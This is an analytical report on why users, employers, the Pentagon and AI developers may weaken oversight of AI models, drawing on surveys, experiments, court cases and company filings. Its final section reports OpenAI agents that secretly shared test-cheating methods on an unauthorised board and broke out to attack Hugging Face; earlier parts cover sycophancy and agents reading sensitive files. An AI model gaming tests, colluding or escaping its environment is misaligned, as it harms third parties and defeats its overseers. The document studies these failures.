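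*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what users preferred, and the qualities they preferred gave them a reason to defend it. Nothing indicates that GPT-4o organised the campaign against its removal or became warm to protect itself.

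Not all of this resistance should be treated as a failure of oversight. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and one told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Wu argues that companies should weigh such experiences when they replace a model, and a company that ignored them could cause harm. Satisfied users' testimony is good evidence of the model's benefits, but it is weak evidence of safety because these users know little about how the model affects other people.

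OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested its removal in August, but retired it in February despite further protests. By then most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI had added settings that made those models warmer. This fits the argument about indispensability, since removing a system is easier once most people have a substitute they accept. But OpenAI also faced more legal pressure by February, so the substitute may not have been the deciding factor. A California judge had just ordered that 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users be consolidated.

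### The promise to let testers block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

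This promise addresses the weakness that HH exposed. If OpenAI keeps it, a tester doesn't have to produce a number to outweigh the A/B results. But OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how serious the concern must be, or who may overrule them. The people who want the launch could still decide whether an objection counts.

There is reasonable evidence that the models improved. Stanford psychiatrists and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. These improvements show that the company worked on the problem, but not what it does when testers object to a model that users like.

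There is less evidence about launch decisions. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the article that Low reposted. The article also reports that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 and spend more time improving it. It doesn't say that they objected to the model's personality or safety, so the launch did not necessarily break the promise. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

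There appears to be no public example of OpenAI blocking a launch with good A/B results because testers disliked the model's behaviour. This is only weak evidence against the company, because companies rarely announce products they decide not to release. To check for one, outsiders would need to see the testers' objections, the A/B results and the final decision for each launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for its records on sycophancy and user retention, which could include some of those decisions.

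## Workers who hide AI use or stop checking AI agents

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o could only ask OpenAI to keep it. Workers who use an AI agent have more direct power, because they can interrupt it, refuse it permission to act, or report its misbehaviour. This makes them the first overseers of most agents. They also get the credit for what the agent produces, so they may gain by watching it less closely or by not mentioning that they used it. There is good evidence that many workers do both, but much weaker evidence that credit is the reason.

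### How many workers hide AI use

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the survey, and a University of Melbourne team ran it independently. Of the employees who used AI at work, 61% had at some point avoided revealing it and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. Some 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, and 48% had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool.

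These figures include people who did so only rarely. If we count only those who answered "sometimes" or more often, 42% avoided revealing their use of AI, 39% presented AI output as their own and 31% broke the rules. The true rates may be higher, since people tend to under-report conduct that others disapprove of, even in an anonymous survey.

Banning AI doesn't seem to stop workers from breaking rules about its use. Gillespie and colleagues found that such rule-breaking was most common in organisations that had banned generative AI, at 67%, and least common in those with no policy, at 33%. A ban may push people to use AI secretly, but companies with the most sensitive data are probably the most likely to impose one.

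There appears to be no 2026 repeat of this survey, and the smaller surveys from that year come mostly from companies with products to sell. Cawley's *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (2026) reports a survey of 13,276 AI users in which 21% had hidden their use from a manager and 36% from coworkers. In Novorésumé's *2026 AI Workplace Survey* (2026) of 1,000 full-time workers in the United States, 53% were not open about using AI, and 23% said that their manager had no idea or that they were actively hiding it. The questions differ too much to show whether concealment is rising or falling.

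Both 2026 surveys also suggest that workers have something to gain. One in six workers in Novorésumé's survey said they had won a promotion with AI-produced work, and the people Cawley describes kept their methods private to protect an advantage over colleagues.

All of this concerns hidden use, not hidden misbehaviour. An employee who doesn't mention that a chatbot drafted a memo usually hasn't hidden anything a security team needs to know. But if she delegates a task to an agent and says she did it herself, her manager has no reason to ask what the agent did.

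### Why hiding it pays

Workers who admit to using AI have good reason to expect that others will think less of them. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI rather than from another source. In the second, people did judge employees described as using AI this way. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, this experiment had 1,215 participants, and the employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. In a further experiment, which the researchers summarise in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants hired workers for a task and had an incentive to choose well. Those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users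 less often.

The size of the penalty varies with the setting. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code and varied only the description of how its author wrote it. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, that measured trust instead of competence. Investors trusted a company 18% less when they learned that AI had helped make its advertisement, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using AI 20% less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also fell, though by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

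Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. Whether workers keep more trust by hiding it therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, hypothetically, that a worker would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 30 if exposed. The worker would lose less trust on average by hiding it as long as the chance of exposure was below two in three. In most offices the chance is probably far lower, since a manager can rarely tell how an employee produced a competent report.

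For a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered some of them better-paid work if an evaluator rated them well. In the group whose evaluator saw only their accuracy, freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and were 79.1% accurate. In the group whose evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's, they switched in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate. These freelancers gave up accuracy to look less dependent on the AI, even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to judge only accuracy.

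The workers were right about how people judge AI use. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, with each rater's pay depending on the other person's accuracy. The raters penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A company that makes everyone disclose their AI use may therefore lose some of the benefit of having AI.

The penalty could shrink as AI becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to coworkers whose performance AI has improved, argues that using AI reveals less about a person once it is standard practice. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees in some workplaces already exaggerate how much AI has helped them. These employees no longer have to hide the agent, but they would find it awkward to report that the tool they have been praising had read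 files it shouldn't have.

### How closely users check what agents do

Most of these experiments concern AI that gives advice or drafts text. The best records of how people supervise agents, which also take actions, come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before each action, such as running a command or editing a file, but users could turn on automatic approval.

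Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still get permission prompts approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%)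 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a disaster than a real developer would. But they also had no bonus or deadline that depended on the agent, so repetition and inattention alone seem to be enough to make people approve dangerous actions.

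Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. About one in five often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without closely reviewing the request. The sample wasn't representative, and the results rely on developers' own accounts of their behaviour.

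### Weaker checking or a different kind of checking

One explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that users benefit from supervising less. Manual approval takes time, and users get credit for finished work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, in which a program vets each action instead of the user, submit about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a developer who gave it up would submit a fifth fewer. Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also had a benefit to lose, since 83% said agents had reduced their workload.

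Knowing about the risks didn't make these developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might hear about more problems. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also reviewed actions less closely and used no more safeguards to make up for it.

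The Melbourne survey found something similar for AI use at work in general. High earners were the most likely to say that AI had improved the quality of their work, and also the most likely to report using it carelessly or inappropriately (70% did). This fits the idea that people check AI less when they gain more from it, but Gillespie and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that senior people may feel entitled to decide how they use AI.

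Anthropic prefers a more favourable explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and step in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate supports this. Data from the company's own staff also support it. Their success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, as we would expect if the agent needed less help. The experiment with the testers supports it too, because little is lost when users drop a check that misses most dangerous commands.

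Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people use it with less friction, so outside data are useful. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users paid attention to the agent's work. They interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to the work after about 46% of their prompts, and they did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent.

The reasons people give for stepping in have little to do with misconduct. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings may simply be more common than risky commands, but we would also expect this pattern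 if users mainly check whether the agent is doing what they want.

This suggests that credit gives a developer a strong reason to catch bad code, because she will have to answer for it, but much less reason to ask whether the agent used someone else's login to write good code. Both explanations could then be right, because users could actively check the result while neglecting how the agent produced it.

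We can't tell from the usage records how much of this neglect is due to the benefits. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. A better test would be to plant the same dangerous command in the work of experienced developers and compare those whose pay depends on output with those on a fixed salary. If both groups missed it equally often, habit would be a better explanation than the benefits.

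### When the person who notices would lose by reporting

A user who notices a problem still has to tell someone. Suppose a developer sees that her agent has read a file of customer passwords to finish a task. If she reports it, she may lose the agent for a while, as the sales manager would. She may also have to admit that she approved the command or switched the prompts off. If she had told her manager that she wrote the code herself, she would also have to take that back. All of these losses belong in B, the overseer's own loss from acting, but only the first comes from the agent's usefulness.

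None of these surveys and experiments measured whether workers report an agent's misbehaviour to anyone. The testers could refuse a command but weren't asked to alert a security team, and developers who reject a bad command may regard the matter as closed. So it is still unknown how often a worker notices something serious and keeps quiet because of what she would lose.

Companies could easily misread a low number of reports, because some users may notice a dangerous command and not report it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that users notice 14% of dangerous commands, about the rate among the testers, and that a company receives seven reports. If users report every dangerous command they notice, there were about 50 dangerous commands. If they report half, there were about 100, and if they report one in ten, about 500. An agent that makes its users more productive could lower the reporting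 rate, and the company would then see better output and fewer reports.

A company could measure the missing rate much as the testers' employer measured refusals. It could place a harmless but obvious breach in the logs of agents that staff use every day, confirm that the staff have seen it, and count how many report it to the security team. Repeating this in teams with different bonus schemes would show whether a personal stake makes people less likely to report a breach.

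Meanwhile, oversight is safer if it doesn't depend on the user's report. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so the evidence may often reach only the person who has a reason to ignore it. Sending the log to someone outside the team would help, as it would in the sales office.

Automatic blocking helps in a similar way. The program behind auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, and it is not credited for finished work. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team customers from 14 August 2026. But it targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and quiet misuse of a valid login could look routine. In a separate test with hostile examples, it still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people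 personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Employers can also reduce what workers lose by reporting an agent. They could supply a replacement agent during the investigation and promise not to punish users who report an action they had approved themselves. Legal protection against retaliation would help a worker who fears dismissal, but it wouldn't make up for slower work. Users who know they can confess later without punishment may check even less. But the evidence from the testers suggests that users may already do little careful checking, and a prompt report at least gives someone else a chance to stop the agent.

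## Claude in the US military: a removal order that users resisted

Reporting a problem with an AI system achieves little unless someone can stop the system. In February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Department of Defense took about seven months to comply. The delay was partly technical, but some users also preferred Claude to its replacements.

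### The dispute and the order

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

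On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave those that relied on them, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase them out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that US forces used Claude in the operation for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Central Command, the military's Middle East headquarters, declined to comment on specific systems.

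News reports disagree about when the designation took effect, but 3 March is the best date to use. Hegseth announced the designation on social media on 27 February. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists a formal determination and a notice to the company, both dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. An April order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also gives 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts later reached different conclusions about them.

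The Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

### The case for each side

The government argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traced his concern to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the operation had involved its model. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the military's access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*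 (Ma, 2026) reports that he worried a guardrail or a refusal could disable the software in the next such fight. Michael said the Department's leaders were alarmed to discover how much they depended on one supplier. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could also build its own moral and policy judgements into a new version of the model without telling the Department.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The company considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. In its brief, Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its contractors, but objects to Hegseth using an anti-sabotage law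 against an American company because of that company's public statements and negotiating position.

So both sides agreed that the Department was free to stop using Claude, and the supplier had offered to help, but removal was still difficult.

### Why removal took months

Some civilian agencies removed Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the order, and Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. But the military had built Claude into other software. The most important example was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps analysts find targets. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from 19 March, Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with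 Claude Code. Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software.

Any replacement also needed approval for classified networks. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* describes Claude as the only model on the military's classified systems at the time of the order. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours, but that didn't put a working model into Maven. In June the Department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

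An IT contractor told Reuters that the Department's IT staff had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI" when the order came. The contractor also said that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In some offices, people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

The war made any loss of speed more serious. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. A commander who gave up Claude before a substitute was ready would have had to slow down or find many more analysts.

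Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely. The Department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The president's deadline was six months. The Department finished sooner than Saunders expected, perhaps because it rushed the approvals.

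### How many people resisted, and why

The main evidence of resistance is the same Reuters report, which draws on about ten people, most of them unnamed, including Pentagon officials, IT contractors and people familiar with Maven. Only two describe deliberate delay. In the version Air Force Times carried, a Pentagon technologist says some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of an unnamed federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

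Neither of them said that people were delaying because they liked Claude better. The IT contractor gave stronger evidence of preference, calling Claude "the best" and saying the Department's career IT staff thought the order was stupid. Developers were also unhappy about losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. But one official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it, and another thought developers shouldn't rely on a single tool. The report supports the claim that many people disliked the order, but it is weak evidence that their dislike slowed the removal.

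Expecting a settlement was reasonable at the time. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Staff who expect their leaders to reverse an order have a reason to keep the old system ready, even if they don't prefer it. They could also keep a system ready after a safety suspension that they expect to be short.

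Later evidence about preferences is mixed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's AI platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to email, so the comparison is not mainly between models. Michael told reporters in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models, and found Grok far faster than both. He was responsible for defending the switch, but his account and the March complaints, which concerned earlier substitutes, could both be accurate if the substitutes had since improved.

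### Telling dependence from preference

The military depended on Claude if removing it would have interrupted necessary work. If Claude made a user's own job easier or their results more impressive, the user had a personal reason to keep it, and only this reason resembles a benefit to an overseer. These users weren't responsible for judging whether Claude was safe, but they had a small part of an overseer's power because they could affect how quickly the order took effect.

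In the National Academies' terms, an analyst has a conflict of obligation if they keep using Claude because a rushed replacement might misidentify a target, and a conflict of interest if they keep using it to avoid spending an afternoon working in Excel. The agents that developers had built involve both conflicts, because the Department would have to pay to rebuild them and the developers would lose something they valued.

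A manager could in principle tell the two motives apart by offering an approved substitute that works equally well and already connects to Maven. Anyone who still delayed would be doing so because they preferred Claude or hoped the order would be reversed. No such substitute existed in March, so the early complaints can't show which motive users had.

The official's remark about careers suggests that F, the penalty for evading the order, was large. But q, the chance of discovery, may have been small for anyone who delayed without openly refusing, because a manager can't easily tell a deliberately slow migration from a technically difficult one.

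Davies's rule on exemptions was a sensible response. Units that wanted more time had to show they had no viable alternative and submit a plan for managing the risk. Davies, rather than the users, decided whether to grant it. A unit that merely liked Claude would have had trouble meeting that standard, although it could still have worked slowly until the deadline.

### The missed deadline

The six-month period from Trump's order ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180-day period ended a few days later. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven, he said, had moved "months ago". He didn't say whether the last 10% was technically harder to move or belonged to more reluctant users.

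On 5 October the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about five weeks late. It was responding to the BBC, whose sources had said that Claude was still widely used. In the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people say the military was using Claude in operations against Iran as recently as the week before. Multiple sources also said the model was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. The BBC's sources included former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Department on AI. Their accounts are better evidence that the military kept using Claude than of why it did.

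The Department gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. It says it completed the phase-out, and it announced neither an extension nor a suspension. Outsiders can't easily check that the phase-out is complete, because much of the work was on classified networks.

### What the courts decided

The lawsuits probably explain little of the delay. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order and one of the two designations, but expressly left the Department free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It was unwilling to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. The Department could therefore keep removing Claude throughout, although the litigation may have given staff hope of a reversal.

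Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The designation under review was based on a law about sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned either. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it.

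On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who may manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority held that the person need not have bad intent. The appeals judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode. According to the D.C. Circuit, restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. One such case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied.

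The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and together they leave the ban on Claude in defence work in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Even if Anthropic wins, the Department won't have to buy Claude again.

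### How far the case tests removal

The order arose from a contract dispute over Anthropic's terms. The government feared that Claude might refuse a task or that Anthropic might alter a later version, but it had not caught the model pursuing aims of its own. Nothing suggests that Claude tried to stay in use, and its users weren't concealing any misconduct. A federal judge found the order unlawful, so some of the users' reluctance to comply may have been reasonable disagreement, and it would be unfair to treat it all as a failure of oversight.

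The case tests whether an authority can quickly remove a model that people rely on. The president gave the order in public, staff feared for their careers if they disobeyed, and the supplier had offered to help, but the Department still missed a six-month deadline. However, it could have acted faster than the seven months it took. Hegseth himself required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the transition. If he had believed that the model was about to cause a disaster, he could have ordered units to disconnect it and accept slower work. The long phase-out shows how much the Department was unwilling to give up for a quicker removal.

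Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and he now wants several suppliers on the same terms. The economic model supports having this fallback, but several suppliers would help less if the same fault affected all their models, because the Department would then have to rely on people who can still do the work without AI. The Department could at least turn to Anthropic's competitors, whereas a developer that depends on revenue from its own model could not replace it as easily.

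## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: revenue, share value and safety decisions

The Department of Defense could end only its own use of Claude, whereas a developer can retrain its model or withdraw it from everyone. The developer is therefore the model's most powerful overseer, but the developer also loses the most by using that power, even if the model does nothing except sell well. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to pause, delay or continue, and their decisions give some evidence of how much these losses matter.

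### What a developer loses by stopping

The most obvious loss is revenue. The Anthropic figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the amended prospectus the company had to file before selling shares to the public. The OpenAI figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC's reporting. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, gives Anthropic's valuation and the timing of the two offerings.

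| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Change from second quarter | Up 47% | Up about 50% |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, leaving out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares |
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round |
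| Public offering | November 2026 | Not before 2027 |

A halt in new releases would quickly hurt Anthropic's revenue. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It would therefore lose little revenue by retiring an old model, but it couldn't stop releasing new ones for long. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, and it would owe much of that even if it had nothing new to sell.

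AI companies can lose a lead over rivals just as easily. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers finding its models less impressive than OpenAI's for a while.

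Both companies also use their models to do their own research. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but engineers would clearly get less done without Claude. As Zvi reads the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that helps build its own successors.

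Finally, staff hold much of their wealth in shares. Anthropic (2026) closed its offering on 20 November after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would reduce the value of their stake by about $1.5 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* predicts that the listing will create thousands of millionaires, on paper, among current and former employees.

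The founders also have most of the formal power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives them jointly 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a trust with no financial interest can elect a majority of the directors. In the economic model, B (the overseer's own loss from acting) is very large for the people with the most authority to act.

Shares can also make their owners more careful, because a disaster could wipe out the shares' value. Someone who must hold shares for ten years should worry about this more than someone who plans to sell next month. Each Anthropic founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million at the final price. According to Mint, founders can dispose of up to 98% of their holdings before they lose their vote, so they could eventually keep control with little of their money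 at risk. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens their private interest in the share price, but someone who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want a high price.

### A 30-day withdrawal in numbers

A company's interest can differ widely from everyone else's. Suppose a developer sees signs that its best-selling model could cause a disaster, and would have to withdraw the model for 30 days to find and fix the fault. The withdrawal would cost $3 billion, close to the $3.3 billion that OpenAI took in during an average 30 days of the third quarter.

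If the disaster happened, the company would bear $30 billion of the damage through compensation, lost customers and repairs. Let p be the chance that the model causes the disaster unless the company withdraws it. Leaving the model on sale has an expected cost of p × $30 billion, so withdrawal pays only when

p > 3/30 = 10%.

Society as a whole would bear $3 trillion. If withdrawal also costs society $3 billion, its threshold is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

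When the chance is 2%, the company would spend $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 billion, so it has a financial reason to keep selling. Society would avoid an expected loss of $60 billion for the same $3 billion. Both thresholds depend on the circumstances, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Company's threshold | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| Customers move to rivals for good, which costs the company another $6 billion | 30% | 0.1% |
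| Customers can't switch, and lose $6 billion worth of work | 10% | 0.3% |
| The company has to pay for $300 billion of the damage | 1% | 0.1% |
| Withdrawal removes only half the risk | 20% | 0.2% |
| An older model replaces most of the sales, so withdrawal costs only $0.6 billion | 2% | 0.02% |

Competition raises the company's threshold but not society's, because rivals gain the sales that the company loses. It can raise both if a rival's model could cause the same disaster, since withdrawing one model then removes less of the risk. Legal liability brings the company's threshold closer to society's, but a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its threshold would be 0.3% even if it were liable for all the damage.

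The example treats p as known, but nobody knows it. One expert may honestly put the chance at 5% and another at 0.01%, and these estimates lead to opposite decisions even for someone who cares only about society. People whose wealth depends on the lower estimate may also find it more convincing. So, as at Barings, it is hard to infer motives from decisions alone.

### OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face attack

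In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran the agents in closed environments, where they were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to share ways of cheating on the test. Some then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers that would raise their scores. There is no evidence that they tried to please or reward anyone at OpenAI. This section uses the attack to examine how OpenAI responded.

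OpenAI had some warning. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant those findings were. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July.

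OpenAI then treated the two models involved differently. It deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had led the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it, according to its 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026). The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, according to Aaj TV's *OpenAI explains how AI models breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the events had not affected the availability of its products.

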